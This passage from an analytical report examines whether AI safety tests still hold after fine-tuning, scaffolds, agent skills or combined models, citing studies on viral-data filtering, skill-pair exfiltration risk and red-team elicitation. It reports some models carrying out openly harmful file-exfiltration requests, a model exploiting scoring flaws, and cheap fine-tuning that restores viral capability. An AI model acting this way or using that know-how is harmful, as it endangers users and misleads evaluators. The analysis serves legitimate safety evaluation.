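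They experimented with protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein much as a language model predicts words. They trained the same design at several sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse on those proteins, especially at larger sizes, and left the rest of their performance nearly unchanged. One test scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins, where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. The largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it.

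Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The computing cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. Because each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart, Maiwald and colleagues could tell when fine-tuning had recovered the whole loss, which most other studies cannot do. However, a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so these averages are weak evidence about other viruses.

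Evo 2 is a larger model that works with DNA. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data. When they asked the unmodified model for such genomes, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews. Two studies then fine-tuned it on viral data, and both restored part of what was missing.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the effects of fine-tuning carried over quickly to species missing from the fine-tuning data if the data included close relatives, but much less to more distant groups. The model improved by about 20% in one test and barely improved in another. Its score for predicting the effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without such filtering. They also found that the internal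 activity of the original Evo 2 already contained some of the excluded information, although its ordinary output did not reveal it, so the fine-tuning may have partly brought out information the model already had.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, included a control that had trained on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives 4. These were the median values:

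| Version of Evo 2 | Viruses in the harmful training set | Viruses kept out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Trained on harmful human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model performed well on the viruses in its training set but only about as well as guessing on the others, where its lead over the control was not statistically significant. It did somewhat better at predicting which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus evade immunity, scoring 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A specialised tool scored 0.8, so someone with that tool would gain little from the tuned Evo 2 on this task. Black and colleagues tested the model's predictions but not whether it could design anything.

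GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out slows or deters attackers rather than stopping them, and notes that this kind of fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill. The computing costs less than $100, so the main obstacles are data and expertise. A language model that can write and debug training code would reduce the expertise needed, so how well the safeguard on the biological model works depends partly on what other AI systems can do.

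### Training matched to a scaffold

Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on the software around it. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four tuned open-weight models and their base models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Models tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, tuned on records from the OpenHands scaffold, had the largest drop, from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent.

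The same results include larger losses. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode could not parse the tool-call format the model had learned. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 fell by 35 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, although its training had mixed several formats.

Thangarajah and colleagues blame the fine-tuning for these losses, because the base models' scores varied less. But the base models started much lower and had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B, the base of three of the tuned models, itself fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, which is a larger proportional loss than any of its three descendants suffered between those scaffolds. Subtracting the base model's score in the same scaffold gives a better idea of what the training added, here in percentage points:

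| Tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

In 15 of the 16 cases the tuned model still beat its base, so some of the gain carried over. The amount varied widely with the pairing of model and scaffold. The Nebius model kept about a quarter of its gain in mini-SWE-agent, while SWE-Lego gained more there than in the scaffold that had supplied its training records. The exact numbers are uncertain because the OpenHands scores of the tuned models come from earlier reports rather than the same team's runs.

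Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that models learn a scaffold's way of planning. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B repair plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8% with no change to its weights. This comparison overstates the plans' effect, because the planner could also explore the code at length before the repair began. They then trained the model on 576 successful records from Claude Code, each with a plan and its execution. The trained model scored 52.8% without an explicit planning step and 55.8% when it wrote its own plan first. Writing its own plan had added 5.4 points to the untrained model's score, but it added only 3 to the trained model's. This suggests that additions can overlap as well as reinforce one another, since the training seems to have already supplied part of what the planning step adds.

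The trained model gained 10 points in Claude Code without an explicit plan, but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence of a transferable skill. Both smaller gains are within run-to-run variation, so the evidence for transfer is much weaker than the evidence for a gain in the original scaffold.

The training method may matter too. In *CoTrace* (2026), a supervised model solved 24.7% of a set of software bugs in mini-SWE-agent, 10 points fewer than before its training, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 36.7%. In a scaffold developed alongside it, the supervised model solved 35.0%, and the number of runs that ended with no repair fell from 155 to 64. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found a similar contrast in an unfamiliar scaffold, where a supervised model produced a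 valid submission 17.7% of the time, against 83.9% for one trained by reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that supervised training rewards exact imitation, including the habits of one scaffold, while reinforcement learning rewards the result. Two studies are too few to establish this as a rule.

Gains from adapting the scaffold instead of the model may transfer more easily to other models. *HarnessNet* (2026) developed a scaffold for simulated household tasks with one small model, then replaced it with a fine-tuned version of that model and with a model from another family. Both replacements did about as well as the original.

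A low score for a tuned model may therefore mean only that the tester used the wrong scaffold. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, but a programmer could probably remove most of the problem by translating the format of the tool calls, so the score doesn't show the model's limit. OpenAI avoided this mismatch by training and testing gpt-oss in similar environments, but this means its results don't show how the tuned model would perform in a scaffold built for that model.

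## Add-ons and models that each pass a check alone

Most people who extend an AI system install something that someone else has written, rather than training the system themselves. Often this is an agent skill, a package of plain-language instructions that may also contain small programs and reference documents. A marketplace can check each package before offering it for download, but perhaps nobody has examined the packages in a user's agent together.

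### Skills and the powers they share

A skill for expense reports might contain instructions on which receipts count, a program that adds them up and the firm's travel policy. According to *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026), agents such as Claude Code and Codex at first keep only each skill's name and description in the model's input. When a task seems to need a skill, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them. It also decides which skills to use, in what order, and whether to pass one skill's output to another.

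Skills have spread quickly since they appeared in October 2025. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one index listed over 1.9 million public skill files by June 2026. ClawHub, a marketplace that scans each submission, hosted more than 65,000 skills.

Agents usually don't separate skills the way a phone separates apps, which each have their own permissions. A skill can list the tools it expects to use, but Gandhi and colleagues assume that this list doesn't isolate the skill. The user gives permissions to the agent as a whole, and all its skills can share its files and conversation. An agent with one skill that reads files and another that sends data can therefore do both in the same session, as in Spera's leaked-file example.

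Some agents isolate skills, restrict network access to approved addresses or ask the user to confirm each step. These measures can reduce the danger considerably, but the studies of skill combinations mostly leave them out.

### 211,575 pairs from one marketplace

Spera's theorem establishes only that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how often this happens among real skills. They attempted to download 5,128 skills from ClawHub and obtained 1,520. Faults in their own software caused most of the download failures they later investigated, but they can't rule out that the missing skills differ from the ones they obtained.

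A scanner searched the text and code of each skill for signs of eight capabilities, including reading files, sending data over a network, using login credentials and starting other programs. Wang and colleagues defined ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities, such as reading files and sending data. A skill failed the check if its own capabilities matched any pattern; 869 skills failed and 651 passed.

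Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. The scanner pooled the capabilities of each pair, compared them with the same ten patterns and flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs matched the pattern of reading files and sending data. Both capabilities are common and usually harmless. For example, an expense tracker has to read files and a messaging tool has to use the network.

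Wang and colleagues treat 22.25% as an upper bound because the scanner was built to miss as little as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. It recorded a capability whenever certain words or fragments of code appeared, so even the phrase "no API keys needed" could count as a sign that a skill handles keys. When a language model labelled 50 of the skills separately, its labels agreed only slightly with the scanner's (average kappa 0.17). For file reading, which matters in most flagged pairs, agreement was close to chance. Even if every label were right, a flag would mean only that the pair has the capabilities needed for harm.

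But the 22.25% figure covers only the ten patterns and excludes pairs that involve any of the 869 skills that failed alone, so it isn't an upper limit on every kind of danger. The scanner may also have missed some capabilities, and the later audit couldn't have shown this because it sampled only flagged pairs.

For the audit, Wang and colleagues counted each match between a pair and a pattern as a separate case. Some pairs match several patterns, so the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 cases. They drew 20 cases for each pattern, 200 in all. Two language models judged every case, then a person reviewed the evidence and made the final decision. A case was valid if both skills really had the capabilities and the harm was plausible. Of the 200 cases, 39 were valid. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurs, they estimated that 18.2% of all cases were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3%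 to 27.4%).

The share of all pairs affected depends on how the valid cases are distributed. If 18.2% of the 78,878 cases are valid, that makes about 14,400 valid cases. Flagged pairs match 1.7 patterns on average. If the same holds for the valid cases, they belong to about 8,600 pairs, so Wang and colleagues estimate the share at 4.05%. They give an upper limit of 6.78%, which assumes that every valid case belongs to a different pair.

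However, the cap depends on the same small sample, and it would be about 10% at the top of the confidence interval. The true share could also be below 4.05%, because some patterns contain others and an actually dangerous pair may match several at once. If every such pair matched three patterns, the share would be about 2.3%.

One person audited all 200 cases and saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The auditor upheld all 159 verdicts on which the two models agreed. Either the models were right every time or their agreement influenced the auditor, and it would take a second, blind audit to find out which. The 4% is therefore a rough estimate, but it would still matter to users. Ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, and on average about two of those would be plausibly dangerous. Real users choose skills that suit their work, so their number could be higher or lower.

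### Whether a model uses the combination

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on a dangerous pair of skills. They put the skills' text into a model's input, gave the model permissive settings and asked it directly for a harmful action that matched one of the forbidden patterns. They recorded the commands the model issued but did not test whether those commands would have worked.

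The results depended heavily on the model. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued all the necessary commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Claude Opus 4.7 took only the first step in eight trials and refused in the other. Six models from other companies received the same requests without tools, so the researchers judged their written answers. Three complied fully in all nine trials, while one did so only once. In a separate batch of 81 trials with abstract descriptions of skills, Claude models attempted the forbidden action 17 times, but never when the researchers hid the instruction in other material.

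Asking a model for something harmful doesn't reveal whether the skills made any difference. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated one request with different skills in the input, using the six models from other companies three times each:

| Skills in the model's input | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the dangerous pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |
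| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

Models complied most often with no skills installed, and no more often with the dangerous pair than with the unrelated pair. Perhaps any extra text distracts a model from the request or makes it more cautious. Eighteen trials are too few for fine comparisons, but there is no evidence here that the dangerous pair made a model more willing to do harm.

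This control could not detect everything a skill might contribute, though. The six models had no tools, so they could comply by agreeing in writing, which requires no capability from a skill. The Claude models had tools, including a command line. An agent with an unrestricted command line can usually read files, send data and start programs without a skill, so a skill mostly adds know-how or access to a particular account. The request also stated the harmful goal openly, so the models didn't need to learn anything from the skills.

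*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du et al., 2026) tested pairs of skills in which one supplied something the other lacked. In one group, the first skill could find a target but not change it, and the second could act on a target but not find one. In a simulated environment, agents with a single skill almost never caused the harm, while agents with both caused it in up to 33.6% of trials. In another group, advisory remarks from one skill raised the share of risky requests that an agent approved from 15.7% to 27.0%. The remarks gave the agent no new power, but it treated them as permission.

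Xie and colleagues designed their cases to be harmful in combination, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But they help explain Wang and colleagues' control, where neither skill supplied anything the request left out.

Wang and colleagues' study is fairly good evidence that, in one marketplace, checks of single skills miss many plausibly dangerous pairs, though the exact number is uncertain. On model behaviour, the study mainly shows that some models carry out an openly harmful request and others refuse. It gives no evidence that installing a particular pair makes a model more likely to do harm. A refusal is also weak evidence of what the same skills would allow if someone replaced the model or fine-tuned away its refusals.

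### Counting only pairs with a working connection

Far fewer combinations count as dangerous under stricter definitions. Li and colleagues examined 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's review and found 612 unsafe chains. In 84 of these, Cisco's scanner had also rated every skill safe. The 13,598 skills form about 92 million pairs, so even if every chain were a single pair, only about one pair in 150,000 would be unsafe, compared with Wang and colleagues' estimate of about one in 25 for their own sample.

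Most of this difference probably comes from the definitions. Wang and colleagues counted a pair if it had the right capabilities and the auditor found the harm plausible. Li and colleagues also required a path along which the agent could see one skill's output and pass it to the next. Among 1,062 popular skills, matching risk labels alone produced 829,462 links, but only 13 chains had such a path. Their program limited how many connections and chains it followed, so it may have missed some.

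Gandhi and colleagues looked for similar paths among 1,587 skills from the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. They found two dangerous combinations, compared with 53 confirmed findings in single skills. Their scanner had detected 99.6% of the dangerous sets in a test adapted from Xie and colleagues' cases, so it can detect combinations. But those sets were designed to be dangerous, and the scanner may do worse on sets that are dangerous by accident.

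These low counts suggest that most pairs with matching capabilities have no ready-made connection. But the counts may underestimate what a determined user could do, because Gandhi and colleagues accept a connection only if it fits the documented use of the skills. An agent with a command line can improvise one, for example by copying a file to a folder that the second skill reads.

### Pairs, triples and larger sets

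The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. With 651 skills, the numbers of pairs and triples are:

651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575

651 × 650 × 649 ÷ 6 = 45,770,725

There are about 7.4 billion sets of four. If a person spent five minutes on each set, checking all the pairs would take nearly nine years of full-time work, and the triples about 1,900 years. A computer can compare lists of capabilities much faster, but testing by running an agent on a long task takes minutes or hours per set.

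This growth is a problem mainly for someone who wants to approve every combination in a marketplace in advance. Each user has only one set of skills installed. Wang and colleagues' checker pools the capabilities in that set, so it doesn't need to examine every subset, and compares them with the ten patterns in under a millisecond.

The paper leaves triples for later work, but under its own rules, checking pairs already catches every unsafe triple of skills that each pass alone. This is because every forbidden pattern of three capabilities contains a forbidden pattern of two. A third skill can still make a pair's match more serious.

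That shortcut fails if the harm requires three parts. Suppose Fern can run a greenhouse unattended only if it can diagnose diseases, order supplies and control the vents. Each skill and each pair of skills would pass, because a grower would still have to do the remaining work. Only a test of all three together, or a rule that names all three, would detect the combination.

The parts can also be whole models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models together even when each one is safe by itself. A marketplace can at least list its own skills, but a developer doesn't know which other models its users have, and some of them may not exist yet when it tests its own.

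### What older fields learned to check

Telephone engineers had a similar problem, called feature interaction, when they added services such as call forwarding to ordinary lines. Suppose Ana has blocked calls from her phone to an expensive number, and Ben forwards his calls to that number. If Ana calls Ben, she reaches the number she blocked, although both features work as designed. Engineers learned to specify how each feature responds to each event, search for events where two features conflict, and decide in advance which feature takes priority.

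Even a security property proved mathematically for each part may not hold for the whole system. A system has the property of non-interference if nothing that users with access to secrets do can affect what other users observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected. McCullough conjectured that they keep it if there is no feedback, meaning that information flows only from one system to the other. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved this and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves the property when there is feedback.

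Another solution is to require a different property of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which a combined system has if all its parts have it. Separate checks can therefore be enough if they test for such a property. A skill scanner that looks for malicious code doesn't, because two skills without any malicious code can still leak a file together. The result about systems without feedback is also of little use for agents, because an agent constantly uses the output of one skill to decide what input to give another.

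Phone apps are probably the closest precedent for skills. Android gives permissions to one app at a time. But an app without permission to make calls can send a request to an app that has it, and the second app will place the call if it doesn't check where the request came from. *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) addressed this with two programs. The first wrote a formal description of each app, including the messages it sends and accepts and the permissions it uses. The second combined these descriptions with a model of Android and searched the whole installed set for violations. When an app changes, only its own description needs rewriting before the set can be checked again. Bagheri and colleagues applied the method to over 500 real apps and found weaknesses in sets of popular ones.

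*MR-Droid* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2017) extended this kind of analysis to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that checking apps one at a time can also exaggerate danger. An earlier tool rated more than 97% of apps vulnerable because it ignored whether any other real app could exploit the weakness. Liu and colleagues instead ranked apps and pairs by the connections between them, such as whether one app could pass data or permissions to the other. When they checked the high-risk warnings by hand, 90% to 100% were correct, depending on the type of risk. The drop from 829,462 label matches to 13 chains among popular skills is a similar result.

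These methods are harder to apply to skills than to apps. Android carries messages between apps according to fixed rules, so a program can predict which messages will arrive. Skills are connected by a language model, which may pass information on in one trial and refuse in the next, or connect two skills in a way that neither skill's author described. Wang and colleagues' trials show how much this can vary between models, so anyone who replaces the model has to check the same set of skills again.

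## Whether separate tests can support a claim of safety

A developer that tests a model one capability at a time has the same difficulty as a marketplace that checks skills one at a time. If the model stays below every threshold, the developer may conclude that nobody can use it to cause the harm in question. Developers rarely spell out the reasoning, but it needs something like these four premises:

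1. The tests cover every capability that the harm requires.
2. The tests measured each capability at the highest level it can reach after release.
3. If every capability is below its threshold, the combination is harmless.
4. Nothing that anyone adds later makes the other premises false.

If all four are true, the released model is safe with respect to that harm, though not necessarily others. The argument leaves out safeguards such as filters. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold can still release it with safeguards, but the case for safety then depends on how well they work.

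The premises about the highest level and about later additions overlap. A better prompt might help Fern read its control panel, a capability the tests covered. An account for ordering supplies lets Fern do something nobody tested, so the list of capabilities may be out of date.

### Whether the tests cover every route to the harm

OpenAI describes how a harm might occur and works back to what a model would have to do, so its list of tests isn't arbitrary. The list also doesn't have to cover every capability involved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that an attacker who finds a weakness in a program must also build an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness. If neither the model nor anyone helping it can build exploits, this kind of attack fails however good the model is at finding weaknesses. Testers therefore need to test for only one indispensable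 capability on each route to the harm.

It is hard to know whether evaluators have thought of every route an attacker could take. An attacker who can't exploit a program may instead write a convincing email asking someone for a password. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and most of them measure how well AI can build exploits. Low scores on those benchmarks would be little evidence of whether an AI could write such an email.

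Testers may also measure a step that was never the main obstacle. OpenAI studied whether language models help people find information about biological threats more than the internet alone does. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that much of this information is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive without infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. OpenAI's newer questions about failed experiments cover some of the laboratory work, but not how someone would get the materials.

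One response is to make a narrower claim. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. The claim covered only the threats METR had named, such as AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, and it projected this measure six months ahead. It said that it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. A claim like this can be well supported, but it offers no assurance about threats that METR didn't consider.

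### Red teams as stand-ins

A test score is an upper bound on what a model can do only if the testers get at least as much out of the model as anyone else will. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer might argue that its testers have done this. The developer asks a group, called a red team, to play the part of attackers who might build a scaffold around the model or fine-tune it. If the red team is at least as capable as real attackers of reaching a dangerous result, its best result is an upper bound on theirs.

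Evaluators can then judge whether the red team is good enough mostly by comparing its labour and skill with the attackers'. In Redwood Research's example, the red team has 100 full-time contractors, and the attackers are terrorists working alone. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely attackers, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't make the model dangerous, the attackers probably can't either. The same team would be a poor stand-in for a government's cyber force.

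This comparison is simplest for a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Real deployments do change, but a developer can treat one as a series of fixed periods. The developer tests a set-up slightly more dangerous than current conditions, then repeats the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers it represents, so it doesn't have to be better than every programmer in the world. If the model stays on secure servers, the developer can respond when a new test shows a dangerous improvement.

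A hosted model doesn't automatically meet these conditions, because the developer can't see most of what its customers add. The developer has to guess what the most dangerous customer has built and test something at least as powerful. Harm could also occur between two tests.

Once the weights are public, the red team has to stand in for everyone who will ever work on them. Redwood Research says that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Even a very large team working in 2026 can't use a training method that someone invents in 2028. The developer can test again in 2028, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. So for open weights, the premise about the highest level depends on a forecast of how methods will improve.

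Even with current methods, a model's highest level of performance can be hard to find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an AI Security Institute test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a result as a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate may not be much of an obstacle. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminal groups could afford.

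*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, likewise finds that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper bounds on capability. Some scores are too high, though an overestimate doesn't make a claim of safety false. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered the figure to about 6 hours after excluding runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the scoring.

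*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, criticises companies for not testing versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. When the post appeared, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is one such test. A commenter added that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet on the day of release. Developers can train and test a specialised version before release, but not one that depends on a method nobody has invented.

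### When low scores add up to safety

The premise that low scores make a combination harmless has a good mathematical defence. Suppose a harm takes five steps and a system succeeds at each 5% of the time, independently. It causes the harm about once in three million attempts:

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

If "low" means that the system almost never manages a necessary step, low scores are very reassuring, whether or not the steps are independent.

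But a score can be below its threshold without being that low. In GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, one threshold was 54% and another 80%. Suppose each of the five steps has a threshold of 54%, and a model succeeds at each half the time. The model passes the safety check on every step, and without help it completes the whole task about 3% of the time. Now someone adds a scaffold with three tries per step and a reliable checker, which raises each step to 87.5%, as in the earlier retry calculation. The whole task then succeeds about half the time:

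0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51

OpenAI's figures come from written questions, so they don't translate directly into success rates for steps, and retries don't always help. But the example shows how a model can stay below every threshold and still become dangerous with one ordinary addition.

The premise can fail even more badly if evaluators test whether each capability is dangerous by itself. In Spera's leaked-file example, the system may be excellent at both steps, though neither is dangerous alone. A person or another model can also do the step the tested model is weak at.

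What rescues the argument is a capability that the harm cannot do without, and that stays low whatever anyone adds. For any system that someone builds on the model:

P(the system causes the harm) ≤ P(the system performs the necessary step)

If a harm requires a step that the model never has more than a 1% chance of performing, whatever anyone adds to it, then the chance of the harm can't exceed 1% either, however strong the model's other capabilities are. But that limit has to hold across repeated attempts, because a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts.

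Suppose the greenhouse's main water valve opens only by hand. No prompt, archive or training will let Fern turn it, so Fern can't run the greenhouse without a grower present, however well it diagnoses diseases. But the developer doesn't control the plumbing, so its claim would hold only until someone fitted a motor to the valve.

Some capabilities are easier to limit than others. Scaffolds, tools, memory and fine-tuning can often make up for missing knowledge or skill. Whoever runs a system can deny it access to a bank account or a laboratory, but someone with a downloaded copy can grant that access. A developer has the strongest case that a model is safe when the model is so far from managing a necessary step that no plausible addition would make it able to.

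A model released by another company can also supply the missing step. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, which mostly reflects exploit-building. Suppose an older model could find software weaknesses but not exploit them, and its developer had relied on that limit when claiming the model was safe. An attacker who could pass the older model's findings to a model like Mythos Preview would no longer be constrained by that limit, even though the older model had not changed.

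### Whether safety scores carry over to a scaffold

Most additions don't change the model's weights, which is the best reason to think that earlier results will still hold. Much of a model's knowledge and tendencies comes from its weights, so a result for the model might hold roughly in any scaffold. The comparisons of coding scaffolds support this somewhat, since replacing one good scaffold with another often made little difference.

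*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether safety scores carry over in this way. It tested six leading models on four benchmarks. These measure whether a model shows social bias, repeats common misconceptions, agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses (sycophancy), and refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call, and combined the answers in a final call.

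Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, and scored 60,112 answers. The table gives the share of safe answers when each model answered directly, then the change in percentage points in each scaffold:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
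| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each changed scores by no more than the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, but its effect varied greatly between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

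The small averages also combine changes in opposite directions. Some bias questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "cannot be determined". The multi-agent scaffold raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage did contain the answer. In a follow-up experiment, telling models to look hard for bias made them more likely to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer, which may explain the drop.

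Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to come from the test. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the calls that handled parts of a question almost never included the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and reran five of the models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. Question format also had a large effect by itself. In another experiment, changing the sycophancy questions from multiple-choice to open-ended raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7% to 53.3%, though Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so part of this gap may come from the scoring.

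A developer with only the direct scores would have been roughly right about two of the scaffolds and far off about the third. The direct scores also wouldn't have shown which models were vulnerable. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had the two highest direct scores, but map-reduce lowered one model's score by 15.5 points and didn't lower the other's.

Gringras measured how models behave, not whether they can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the scaffolds had no web access or retrieval. The study therefore shows that a developer needs evidence before assuming that a low score for a dangerous capability will carry over to a scaffolded model, but not that the score would fail to carry over. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, which might have affected that model's results, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Opus 4.6 was excluded.

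Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately and not basing a release decision on a single combined safety score. The second recommendation rests partly on an estimate of how reliable such a score is, which was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimate came from six models and four benchmarks, which are too few to tell whether a combined score is useful.

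### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument's premise because they think that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. A phishing email may contain only a reminder about a deadline and a link. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write all such emails only by refusing ordinary ones too. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

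They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would keep red teaming as an early warning of what attackers can do with AI, but see no point in testing whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They also want outside groups to lead this work. A developer that builds a powerful attack system around its own model may have to admit that it is releasing something people can use for attacks, so it has a reason not to try very hard.

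Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

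Cullen's position seems right for capability tests. The phishing example is a strong argument against relying on refusals, because a model often can't tell what a user intends. Capability tests avoid this problem, because the user's intent makes no difference if a harm requires a step that neither the model nor anything around it can perform. A safety claim based on such a test still depends on what surrounds the model, as with the greenhouse valve, so it never applies to the weights alone.

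*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later restatement of Narayanan and Kapoor's position published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that policies to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. It favours distributing defences across society. A safety claim that relies on a model lacking one indispensable capability has a similar weakness, since it fails completely if someone finds another way to supply that capability.

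On the rival view, tests of the model, though imperfect, remain the best guide. Nobody can test every system that people will build, but all systems built on a model start from the same weights. Most gains in capability come from better models, according to this view, and developers are better than outsiders at bringing out what a model can do. They have versions that don't refuse, large computing budgets and detailed knowledge of how they trained the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss study drew on all three.

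Some of the best evidence for this view comes from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR usually tests models in two general scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe, and people had asked whether commercial coding products would do much better. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then repeatedly resampled the results to compare the scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if they were equally good, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

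The test covered two models from 2025 working without human help, whereas the products are mostly for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR thinks small changes to the products might improve the results moderately. All the scaffolds were also complete, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding a missing part. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the harness preserved relevant information in long runs, and on ARC-AGI-3 two memory settings tripled another model's score.

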